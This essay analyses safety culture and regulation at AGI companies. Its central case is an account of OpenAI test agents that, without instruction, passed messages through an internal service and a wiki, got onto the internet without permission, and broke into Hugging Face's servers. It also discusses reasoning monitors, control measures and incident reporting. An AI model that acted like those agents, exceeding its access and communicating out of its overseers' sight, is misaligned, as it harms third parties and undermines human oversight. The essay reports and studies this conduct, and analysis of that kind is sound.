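Two senior researchers who still worked at Anthropic publicly backed Coxon's warning about the danger of AI. Evan Hubinger leads the company's research on alignment, or making AI act as people intend. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for making superintelligent AI safe. Samuel Marks, who leads research there on overseeing AI, said that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

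Their remarks are alarming about AI but mildly reassuring about Anthropic, since people who fear retaliation do not usually side publicly with someone who has just denounced their employer. However, a safety culture depends on employees reporting things like a manager cutting a test short, which takes more courage than saying AI is dangerous at a company that says so itself.

The evidence about speaking up at OpenAI is more troubling, though thin. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) cites press reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, shortly before Robinson's essay. Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch's report on Robinson's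 resignation did not connect it to the dismissals. The dismissals may have been justified, but colleagues who don't know the details could still conclude that it is safer to keep quiet.

Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked on safety research at OpenAI for two years, gives a more favourable account in *Openness on OpenAI*. He wrote it in 2024, after both leaders of his team had resigned. He said he had encountered no contempt for safety at the company, but admitted that he had mostly dealt with people who cared about it.

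Resignations are a biased sample of employees' views. Employees who think their company is careful have no reason to leave over safety, and newspapers do not report that they stayed. People who leave have also seen only part of the company, and may have other grievances. Their most useful testimony is about specific events that others can check.

Some current employees are also concerned about safety. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter to ask the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). The letter is good evidence that many insiders want the option of slower progress, but we can learn little from it about whether an ordinary employee can stop unsafe work in practice.

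Robinson, Coxon and Sharma held different jobs at two companies, and all three describe a gap between good intentions and what the company does. Their agreement makes their testimony more credible, and the gap they describe means that sincere concern for safety is weak evidence of a good culture. Haddon-Cave came to a similar conclusion about Britain's Ministry of Defence after the loss of the Nimrod.

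An anonymous survey would be better evidence than any number of resignations, because it would also reach employees who are content. An AGI company could ask its staff the questions that Morrow and colleagues asked nuclear workers, such as whether they are afraid to report their mistakes, and publish the results.

### Six weeks of warnings

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. The tests measured how well the agents could find and exploit weaknesses in software, so OpenAI had turned off some safeguards. OpenAI later found that the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

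The table follows OpenAI's account of what its staff knew and did.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI's staff did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | Agents exchanged messages through an internal service and reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed some of this |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert | Responders traced it to the messages and a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
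| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocked out the internal service | Responders opened a security incident and fixed the weaknesses they had found |
| 7 July | | Staff resumed the tests |
| 8–13 July | Agents got back onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face | Nobody connected the agents with the intrusion |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion | OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected |
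| 19–20 July | A security tool raised an alert about activity in OpenAI's own systems | Staff stopped the tests and discovered the link to Hugging Face |

By 27 June the responders had found that agents in a test were sending one another messages and using the internal service to reach other parts of the network. Yet when the service failed a week later, the leaders handling the incident did not know that the agents' message board existed or why it mattered. They fixed the technical weaknesses they knew about, but the agents were on the internet again the day after the tests resumed.

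OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's president avoided journalists' questions during the investigation, but that OpenAI promised to publish a technical report. OpenAI published the report on 26 August and wrote in it that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary OpenAI published the same day, went further and said that the signals "should have" done so.

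Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, gives a harsher account, in which the team that saw the messages in May decided not to interfere and not to tell anyone more senior. OpenAI states only that the relevant leaders were unaware of the messages, which could also mean that someone passed on a warning that never reached them.

Mowshowitz also complains that OpenAI's technical report contains none of its employees' reasoning. The on-call staff may have thought the activity was harmless, doubted that they had the authority to stop a test, or worried about what their colleagues would say if they did. The omission is serious because each explanation implies a different fault in the culture, and outsiders cannot tell which is right.

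OpenAI may have had legal reasons to leave this out. Its outside lawyers took part in the investigation, and *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in the week it published its findings. An AGI company that investigates itself cannot count on the legal protection that official findings have after a US air crash, so it has a reason to be vague about who decided what.

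### A barrier that was not in use

In a bow-tie diagram of these tests, the central event would be agents gaining access to systems outside the test. One preventive barrier would be software that monitors the reasoning a model writes out. OpenAI used such software on many of its training runs and on most of its staff's work with coding agents, but not on these tests. In August, OpenAI estimated that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

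A team drawing this diagram in May could easily have included a box for monitoring, because the company had the software. The box should have been red under the usual colour scheme, but the team would have known that only if somebody had asked whether the monitor was running on this particular test.

Safeguards that block attacks would have hidden what the models could do, so OpenAI had a sensible reason to turn them off. That reason hardly applies to software that only monitors and sends alerts.

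The security tool that did raise an alarm on 27 June detected the problem, and staff made a decision, but the test kept running. By Johnson and colleagues' rules, the tool was therefore only part of a barrier. OpenAI now recommends "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls" in its technical report, which is close to the principle of independent barriers that chemical engineers had written down by 2018.

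### A stop command that nobody gave

An analyst using STPA would look instead at the commands, two of which went wrong. On 27 June, no one gave the command to stop the test. On 7 July, the command to restart came too early, before the people in charge understood what the agents had been doing.

Poor feedback is the likely cause of both. The people with the power to stop or restart the tests needed to know what the team had seen in May and what the responders had worked out in June. This information was inside the company for up to six weeks before the intrusion.

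Unclear authority may have contributed too. In June, the month of the alert, Carlucci and colleagues reported that AGI companies' public documents named nobody with the authority to pause a model. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests its internal rules were not clear enough either.

### Would an analysis have changed the decision?

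No analysis in the spring could have listed every weakness the agents later used, because some were unknown even to the software's makers. STPA does not require such a list. An analyst would take the command "stop the test", ask when failing to give it would be dangerous, and write a requirement such as "staff must stop a test if agents communicate outside it or reach the internet without permission".

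If the instructions for on-call staff had included that requirement, staff would only have had to check whether the condition was met, rather than weigh the danger against the value of the test. The responders had already established that it was met. The rule would also have protected whoever gave the order, just as Michigan's nurses could point to an agreed checklist when they stopped a doctor.

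OpenAI has since written a similar rule. For the most severe alerts from its monitoring of models' reasoning, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June the responders had found that the alert was real, so the new rule would have required them to pause the test if the company rated such an alert as most severe.

An earlier analysis may not have produced this rule. The agents' task in the test was to break into software, so probing a network may have looked like part of the job. Analysts from the same teams might have made the same assumption, particularly after a month in which such behaviour had led to nothing worse. This would be another instance of the normalisation of deviance.

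A rule can also seem much less disruptive in hindsight than it would be in practice. Suppose staff receive 20 such alerts a month and one in 200 precedes a serious intrusion. Both figures are invented, and OpenAI has not published the real ones. Staff who paused a test after every alert would do so 240 times a year to prevent about one serious intrusion. If each pause lasted two hours, they would lose 480 hours of testing a year. People with deadlines would soon ask for exemptions, and leaders would have to refuse most of them.

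Stopping the test on 27 June would not have been enough by itself, because the tests stopped briefly in early July and the intrusion came after they resumed. Staff also needed a rule that nobody could restart a test until somebody had explained the agents' behaviour.

If OpenAI had commissioned an analysis but not acted on it, the decision on 27 June would probably have been the same. But if the analysis had led to rules for stopping and restarting tests, and on-call staff had believed that their managers would support them, the intrusion might well not have happened.

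### After the intrusion

OpenAI's response was expensive. It shut down the family of models mainly responsible and paused part of the training of its latest models intended for release. In late August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. It also moved staff to security and safety work, and it now requires monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning in all training and tests where they use tools. It is building a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds to an alert.

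One event in Robinson's essay helps show whether OpenAI's habits changed along with its rules. According to 华尔街见闻, he wrote that the company's safeguards failed again soon after it had strengthened them. The monitoring system raised an alarm but did not shut the model down, and a person ended the training run two and a half hours later. If the 30-minute rule applied to that alarm, the response took five times as long as it should have. Even so, stopping the run within hours was better than what happened in June.

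Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have lost control of tests. Sabin reports that in the weeks after the intrusion, both companies disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Robinson mentions that Anthropic had admitted to disabling some of its own safeguards through a configuration error.

These disclosures show that several companies have this problem, but they are too brief to show whether staff at Anthropic or Meta also missed warnings. The number of incidents a company discloses is a poor basis for ranking it because, as with pilots' reports to NASA, a higher number can mean more mistakes or more honesty. A company that publishes more than 30 pages about its own failure can look worse than one that publishes nothing. Independent reviewers with access to unpublished material, such as the evaluation group METR in its October 2026 review of Anthropic, can judge better.

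### A model held back

The best evidence in OpenAI's favour is that it shelved the launch of its model GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026. Constantin reports that the model had failed the company's own safety tests.

In this case, leaders gave up a launch after their staff ran a test and got a bad result, which is how a working safety culture should respond. Boeing, in contrast, kept its assumption about pilots' reactions after a bad result in a simulator. A cancelled launch also shows employees whether their managers mean what they say about safety, much as a delayed restart does at a nuclear plant.

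OpenAI was also under unusual pressure at the time. The intrusion had happened only two months earlier, and several state attorneys general had asked the company to preserve documents. Another public failure would have done it serious harm, so a company with little concern for safety might have made the same decision. Cancelling a launch when under less pressure would be stronger evidence of concern for safety.

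The delay was also fairly short, because OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI had no reason to wait longer if it fixed the problem in a few weeks, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did without knowing what changed between the two models.

Release decisions also leave much of the danger unaddressed. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI never intended to sell. A company could withhold every doubtful product and still have serious accidents in its own tests. For that kind of risk, the summer pause in training is more relevant evidence than the cancelled launch.

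In September, OpenAI's foundation also appointed Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI, to its board. 华尔街见闻 reports that he joined the committee with the final say on safety decisions, and that he sees a real risk that AI will very soon cause a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. Kroll and colleagues warned that an official critic has little effect without information and influence. Christiano's committee has formal power, but the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the message board, so they could not have told a committee about it.

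Robinson's criticism is compatible with these decisions. A company can rush from one launch to the next and still stop when a model clearly fails a test. An ambiguous result, like the alert on 27 June, may be more dangerous, because then somebody has to argue for stopping.

### Can a company learn safety by releasing products?

Robinson criticizes OpenAI's basic approach as well as its speed. The company calls this approach "iterative deployment", which means releasing a system, looking for problems as people use it, and improving the safeguards. OpenAI argues that AGI will arrive through a series of gradually better systems, and that developers can learn from each one how to make the next one safe.

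The argument for learning from use is reasonable for a technology with no record of failures. Nobody can list in advance everything a trained model might do, and millions of users will find problems that a small team of testers would miss. Older industries also learn from use, through pilots' reports to NASA and hospitals' reports about medical devices.

The Hugging Face intrusion provides some support for OpenAI's view. Afterward, OpenAI tested how often its models would attack computer infrastructure during the same kind of cybersecurity test. When it added the instructions and software that surround a model in ChatGPT, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100. An automatic reviewer that OpenAI uses in its products would also have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. These safeguards were better than the ones around OpenAI's internal tests, and OpenAI presumably improved them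 partly by watching how customers used its products.

But before pilots and hospitals report problems with a machine, someone has already had to show that it is acceptably safe. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, made a related objection when the company set out its approach in 2025. According to Fortune (2025), he thought OpenAI was subtly shifting the burden of proof, so that it would release a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The FAA puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. Who bears it matters more than usual for AI because the evidence is so often unclear.

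Robinson objects that trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", and that these get bigger as the systems become more capable. Learning can compensate only if the number of failures falls faster than the harm from each one grows. Suppose that every year a company learns enough to halve its number of serious failures, but the harm from each one triples. The expected harm then grows by half every year (0.5 × 3 = 1.5), and after five years it is more than seven times as high (1.5⁵ = 7.6). If one of those failures is irreversible, the company can't use what it learns from it.

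Nobody knows the real rates, so this calculation cannot show that OpenAI's approach will fail. The events of summer 2026 are better evidence of whether the company learns quickly enough. Trial and error works best when the errors are small, and OpenAI had two small ones, in May and June, that did it almost no harm. It changed its rules only after a third error had harmed another company. An organisation that relies on learning from its mistakes needs employees who report minor ones and leaders who hear about them, so it depends on a safety culture even more than an organisation that plans everything in advance.

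## Do AGI companies gain or lose by adopting the methods?

Analysing hazards is cheap. Google's pilot of STPA took two engineers five months, part-time. Even if they had worked full-time at a hypothetical and generous $1 million a year each, the pilot would have cost about $830,000. Acting on the results can cost far more, because a company may have to delay or cancel a release if it finds a danger it can't fix before launch.

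### A delay that pays for everyone except the company

In an invented example, an analysis finds that a new model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that would do $500 billion of damage. An eight-week delay to repair the safeguards would reduce that chance to 0.5% and cost the company $1 billion. The reduction in risk is worth $2.5 billion to society (0.005 × $500 billion), so the delay would have a net benefit of $1.5 billion.

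The company, however, can lose no more than it is worth. If that is $50 billion, the delay reduces its expected loss by only $0.25 billion (0.005 × $50 billion), so it releases the model on time. Its managers can reach this decision without being reckless or dishonest, by counting only the company's losses.

The same company would pay for any equally effective repair that cost less than $250 million. If delay costs $125 million a week, it would accept a delay of just under two weeks. A company can therefore use bow-tie analysis or STPA sincerely, fix most of what it finds, and still leave the problems that are most expensive to fix.

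The gap is wider for the catastrophes Koessler and Schuett had in mind, which would kill several million people. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, three million deaths amount to $30 trillion. Halving a 1% chance of that loss is worth $150 billion to society, but still only $0.25 billion to the company.

All this assumes everyone accepts the 1% figure. If the true chance is 0.1%, the delay is worth only $0.25 billion to society, and releasing on time is the right decision. Estimates for AI are rough enough that an executive who wants to launch can choose the lower figure in good faith.

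### Liability, insurance and a binding agreement

Liability would change the decision if the company had to pay for more of the damage. The company breaks even on adopting the methods when it stands to lose $200 billion, since 0.005 × $200 billion is $1 billion. But no court can collect $200 billion from a company worth $50 billion. The law is also unsettled. Forlini (2026) notes in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* that it is unclear whether OpenAI's agents count as an extension of the company. If managers see only an even chance that a court would hold the company liable, the break-even loss doubles to $400 billion.

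Insurance can work better, because the company pays before anything goes wrong. A fair premium to cover the whole $500 billion would be $5 billion at a 1% risk and $2.5 billion at a 0.5% risk, so the delay would save the company $2.5 billion. This requires an insurer that can tell whether the company has repaired its safeguards. If the premium is the same either way, insurance makes the incentive worse, because the company no longer loses anything in a disaster.

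No insurer is likely to offer $500 billion of cover. The nuclear industry's shared pool of about $15 billion would pay for 3% of that. The basic terms of cover for AI are also uncertain. Insurers have made requests to governments about excluding AI risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle these quickly, one way or the other. They also want government buyers to require developers of the most advanced AI to have explicit cover for AI-related risks.

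A binding agreement between competitors would lower the cost of the delay rather than raise the cost of the disaster. Suppose $0.8 billion of the delay's $1 billion cost comes from customers who move to a competitor during the eight weeks. If every competitor must delay too, those customers stay, and the delay costs $0.2 billion.

| Arrangement | Cost of the delay to the company | What the delay saves it | Does it delay? |
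| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It can lose at most $50 billion | $1 billion | $0.25 billion | No |
| It is liable for all $500 billion and can pay | $1 billion | $2.5 billion | Yes |
| Full insurance, with a premium that follows the risk | $1 billion | $2.5 billion | Yes |
| Full insurance, with the same premium either way | $1 billion | Nothing | No |
| Its rivals must delay too | $0.2 billion | $0.25 billion | Yes, narrowly |

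The agreement has to be binding because each company would do best by going ahead while the others waited, since it could then keep its own customers and take some of theirs.

### What slowing down costs OpenAI

The real figures are uncertain, but OpenAI's finances give a sense of scale. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, with an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. If a delay cost OpenAI $1 billion, it would lose the equivalent of about nine days' revenue. OpenAI could survive that, but because it loses money, it depends on investors, who may want to see new models.

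OpenAI has nevertheless slowed down. It had just paused the training of its Astra model for two weeks when its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an interview, "I think it is a good time to slow down" (quoted in Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi). *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring also needs about a fifth more computing power. It will need that extra power for as long as it stays on, so somebody will have a reason to question it whenever computing power is short.

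Anthropic, meanwhile, saw no need to pause. It may have been right about its own models, but a company that stops training while its main rival continues risks losing customers, which accounts for most of the cost in the example.

OpenAI's pauses are evidence that an AGI company will sometimes accept a delay without an agreement. But they followed the Hugging Face intrusion, so they aren't evidence of what the company would do if an analysis identified a danger before any incident.

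A company with other products ready may also lose less from a cancelled release than it appears to. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) links to a report that OpenAI launched Dots, a set of always-on agents, less than a day after delaying GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Who can tell the company to wait?

Selling shares to the public could make a delay harder, because shareholders can press managers to put profit first. OpenAI and Anthropic took steps toward a stock-market listing in 2026, and both have arrangements meant to limit this pressure.

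Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that scrutinises OpenAI's restructuring, reports that the company's directors must consider only its mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, in decisions about safety and security. Directors who followed this rule in the example would use society's $2.5 billion instead of the company's $0.25 billion, and would delay. The group is cautious about how much power this gives the board's safety committee, which it says "supposedly" has an effective right to halt releases.

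Anthropic's structure concentrates control in fewer hands. According to Fortune's report on the company's filing of 26 October 2026, public shareholders have almost no say. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by a company of theirs. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and they can do so without losing that vote.

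Public shareholders could not force Anthropic's leaders out for either delaying or rushing a model. The structure lets a small group choose a costly delay, but that group still needs revenue to pay for the next model. The trust's power has no end date, although an amendment could change it.

Employees have money at stake too. Forlini writes that OpenAI's listing could bring its staff and executives payouts of millions or even billions of dollars. An evaluator who owns shares has a reason to want the company to avoid a scandal, but also a reason not to delay a launch shortly before the listing. INSAG's warning about bonuses that depend on output alone also applies to share prices if output drives them.

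### The antitrust obstacle

The simplest remedy for competitive pressure is for rivals to agree to slow down together, but US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on a slower pace. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day.

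Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they allege that the exchange amounted to an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of their subscriptions. They want to represent paying subscribers across the US.

The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down by itself. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports their argument that the law forbids companies to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". On this argument, the company in the example may delay alone at a cost of $1 billion but may not arrange with its rivals to delay at a cost of $0.2 billion each. The complaint also cites a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged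 "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The employees offered this pressure as a reason for governments to help, but the subscribers present the statement as an early sign of coordination.

Four public statements on one day are much weaker than a binding agreement. Nobody promised a specific delay, and no company could have punished another for breaking its word. Even if the lawsuit fails, it could discourage companies from negotiating a firmer agreement.

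Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the US government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. The plaintiffs accept that companies may ask for regulation or an exemption, but President Trump has rejected calls for regulation. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the request as a bid for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. The administration's charge of "moat-digging" is that established companies want to keep newcomers out.

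That suspicion is reasonable, because companies that agree to release models more slowly could also use the agreement to protect their prices. Sharing the results of hazard analyses looks easier to defend. If one company finds that its agents can leave messages for one another through an internal service, it can warn its rivals without anyone promising to delay a product. Such warnings would help companies make the cheap repairs, but a company facing the $1 billion delay would still bear that cost alone.

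### When a written hazard becomes evidence

A hazard analysis leaves a record that the company knew about a danger. If the company releases the model anyway and someone is hurt, that record could be the most useful document in the case against it, whereas a company that never did the analysis would have no such record.

Officials have already quoted OpenAI's disclosures back to it. In August 2026 a group of state attorneys general (2026) cited its statement about the safeguards it had turned off for the Hugging Face tests, and warned that they intended to take "decisive action". The following month, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter pointing out that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra after describing it as "less monitorable" than earlier models. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing that weakness and may have had good reasons to release the model anyway, but a reader of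 the letter sees only that it recorded a hazard and then launched the model.

These officials relied on statements that OpenAI had chosen to publish, but subpoenas can reach private records. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that a coalition of 42 states demanded company records in June about matters such as advertising and how OpenAI keeps users engaged. A similar demand after an accident could cover every bow-tie diagram and list of cancelled tests.

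Lawyers might therefore advise staff to write less, or to write more vaguely. According to Fortune (2026), unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks that the company's agents had used a German wiki as a message board, and that executives had pressed them not to talk about it. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured the employees, which doesn't answer the claim about executives. It also argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents.

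Not knowing about a hazard is not a safe defence, though. A plaintiff could ask why a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars had not spent $830,000 on an analysis that researchers had recommended since 2023. That question becomes harder to answer as more companies use these methods. A record of a hazard that the company fixed would also help its defence. The legal risk is greatest when a company records a serious hazard and does nothing, so it has a legal reason either to act on the hazards it finds or to avoid looking for them.

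Brundage and colleagues propose "safe harbors", legal protections for good-faith safety research and auditing. They want the protections to apply only if auditors follow best practice, and want governments to draft them without leaving a gap in liability. Companies would have much less reason to avoid looking for risks if the law protected them when they looked, but not when they ignored what they found.

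### When care pays

Companies might gain from adopting the methods because incidents cost money long before they become disasters. By early August, OpenAI had used 3 million hours of chip time to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion. Experts told Forlini this was worth $4 million to $15 million, though OpenAI may have taken the computing power from its existing research budget.

The company then widened the search to other things its agents had done. The review was costing "over half a million dollars a day", according to OpenAI's update of 30 September, which Zahn quotes in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*. OpenAI was using about 7,000 chips to search 50 petabytes of records and had notified more than 100 organisations. A notification does not necessarily mean that the agents reached private information.

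At the generous rates above, the whole STPA pilot costs less than two days of this review. That is a strong argument for doing the analysis but a much weaker one for delaying a release, because the review would have to run for about five and a half years to cost $1 billion.

A fall in the company's value could cost far more. Forlini expects OpenAI's handling of the intrusion to affect its share price when it lists. If investors value the company at $1 trillion, in line with Harvey's title, a fall of 1% is a loss of $10 billion. A $1 billion delay would then pay for itself if it cut the chance of such a fall by ten percentage points. After several incidents in one summer, a reduction that large is conceivable. A company worth $1 trillion has much more to lose than the $50 billion in the example, although its delays probably cost more too.

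Customers can react as well. OpenAI's agents had used the websites of four Australian government bodies, among others, without authorisation, and OpenAI offered Australia credits from a $1 billion fund. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, the Australian government's inquiry, examines reporting obligations, criminal offences and incentives for companies to develop AI safely.

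These rewards are largest for preventing frequent, visible incidents, such as agents breaking into websites. They give a company much less reason to guard against a rare catastrophe. Preventing the smaller incidents may still lower the risk of a catastrophe where both have the same cause, such as tests that nobody monitors.

### Paying for the document or for the decision

Suppose a government department will sign a $200 million contract only with a company that has a written hazard analysis. A company spends $830,000 on the analysis, files it and wins the contract. It would earn the same from the contract whether or not it then delayed a dangerous release. Investors who look for a risk report before a share sale, and insurers who ask for a diagram once a year, create the same incentive.

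The department could instead reserve the right to suspend payments if the company releases a model while its own analysis shows an unrepaired hazard. Releasing the model would then put $200 million at risk. One such contract would not offset a $1 billion delay, but five would. The clause would also give the company a reason to leave the hazard out of its analysis, so the department would need an independent reviewer to check the analysis.

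Brundage and colleagues want public buyers to require outside audits, with stronger requirements in areas such as health and defence, where a failure would do more harm. They also propose that an audit's conclusions lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A company that told its auditor it monitored every test, then stopped monitoring one, would lose the benefit of the audit until it restored the monitoring or the auditor reassessed it. That would reward the company for keeping what it told the auditor accurate, provided the auditor could find out about the change.

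## What can stand in for an established regulator?

An auditor can find out that a company has stopped monitoring a test only if the company lets the auditor look. An established regulator doesn't need the company's permission to demand a hazard analysis, judge whether the analysis is good enough, inspect the workplace, investigate accidents and near misses, or stop the activity.

The power to stop makes the other four effective. AECL needed regulators' agreement to put the Therac-25 back into routine use, and Peach Bottom closed only when the NRC, rather than INPO, told it to. As of December 2026, no authority has all five powers over AGI companies, though the European Union's comes closest.

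### Europe: a duty to model the risk

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on the companies behind the most capable general-purpose models. They must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms that come with the models' capabilities, and report serious incidents. The Act gives little detail about how to meet these duties, so the European Commission appointed independent experts to draft a Code of Practice. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the safety commitments.

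The Code is voluntary, though ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) calls it the "default and straightforward means" of showing compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025. Meta refused. It still has the same duties under the Act but must show another way that it meets them.

Signatories promise to "use at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods". The commitment does not name specific methods such as bow-tie analysis or STPA, and a company may express the resulting estimate as a rough category such as "moderate". But the company must be able to justify its choice of method if asked by the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. That could include explaining why it had never tried STPA.

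The AI Office also receives a report on each new model, normally by the time it goes on sale. In it, the company has to explain why it considers the risks acceptable and what foreseeable changes would make that explanation wrong. The report must include at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. If a model misbehaved in 10% of runs, five samples would include a bad run only about 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵), compared with more than 99% for 50 samples.

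Companies have to keep these reports accurate. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its safety argument, it must redo the assessment before customers get the new version. This rule could catch cases like the earlier STPA example, in which an approval stays in force after engineers have changed the model. Companies may also have to update a report after a near miss.

The company still sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, as it would under ISO 31000. It has to justify them and leave a safety margin, including for the possibility that somebody switches off a safeguard.

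### Can a code require a culture?

Companies that sign the Code also promise to "promote a healthy risk culture". Samwald and colleagues list signs of one, including anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, reporting channels that people use, and no retaliation against those who go to the authorities. INSAG looked for similar outward signs at nuclear plants. But the Code offers its signs only as examples, so a company can sign it without surveying its staff.

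The Code is firmer about who is responsible for what. A large company can meet this commitment by, among other things, giving a board committee oversight of risk and assigning the monitoring of risk to an executive who does not also run research or product development. These roles would fill some of the gaps that Carlucci and colleagues found in companies' public documents, but the Code's list of responsibilities does not cover who can stop a test in the middle of the night.

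### What the AI Office can enforce

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are four months old, so there is little evidence yet of how the Commission will use them.

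At OpenAI's recent revenue of $10 billion a quarter, the largest possible fine would be about $1.2 billion (3% of $40 billion a year). In the earlier example, the company gained $0.75 billion by launching on time instead of delaying. A $1.2 billion fine would offset that gain only if the company saw at least a 62.5% chance that the Commission would impose it (0.75 ÷ 1.2). The threat of withdrawal could be more persuasive, because a company gains little from launching on time if it then loses its European customers.

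The Act is weakest on what happens inside the companies. Its definition of general-purpose models excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they go on sale. The Act may therefore not have covered the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

For a model that the Code does cover, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved. It must later submit a root cause analysis that covers the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed. The company could still leave out why its staff let a test continue, as OpenAI did in its report on the intrusion.

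### California and New York: publish a policy and follow it

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company assesses catastrophic risks and takes account of recognised standards. Before releasing a new model, the company must also publish a summary of its assessments. It can choose its own method, and no official has to approve the result. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, a thousandth of the cost of the delay in the example.

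SB 53 does more for staff who raise concerns. It bars companies from retaliating against employees who report a serious danger to the authorities or to a manager who can act on it, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But these protections only cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices agents leaving one another messages might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report illegal conduct.

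Companies must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Losing control of a model counts as one if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An intrusion that injures nobody may meet neither condition, so companies might not have to report the kind of early warning that NASA's reporting system was built to collect.

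New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, also requires companies to publish a policy and lets them choose the method. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, but it adds no whistleblower protections. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed the ban.

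The table compares these authorities with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models with the companies' consent.

| Power | EU AI Office | California and New York | UK AISI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demand an analysis | Yes, but no named method | A published policy and reports | No |
| Judge its quality | Yes | Mainly whether the company follows its own policy | Can give an opinion |
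| Inspect | Can demand documents and access to models | No routine inspections | By agreement |
| Investigate | Receives incident reports and can demand more information | Receive incident reports and can sue | By agreement |
| Stop a release | Can require restriction or withdrawal in the EU | No | No |

### Two proposals for Congress

The main federal bill is the Frontier Act. In October 2026 Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the draft as a variation on the Frontier Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others.

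The draft's critics focused on the powers to evaluate models and to block them. According to The Next Web, outside evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called this weaker than the Frontier Act.

The court test would be very hard to meet. In the earlier example, a government lawyer could hardly argue that a 1% chance of disaster made the danger imminent, even though society would clearly have been better off with a delay. The draft would also put the burden of proof on the government, the reverse of the FAA's approach.

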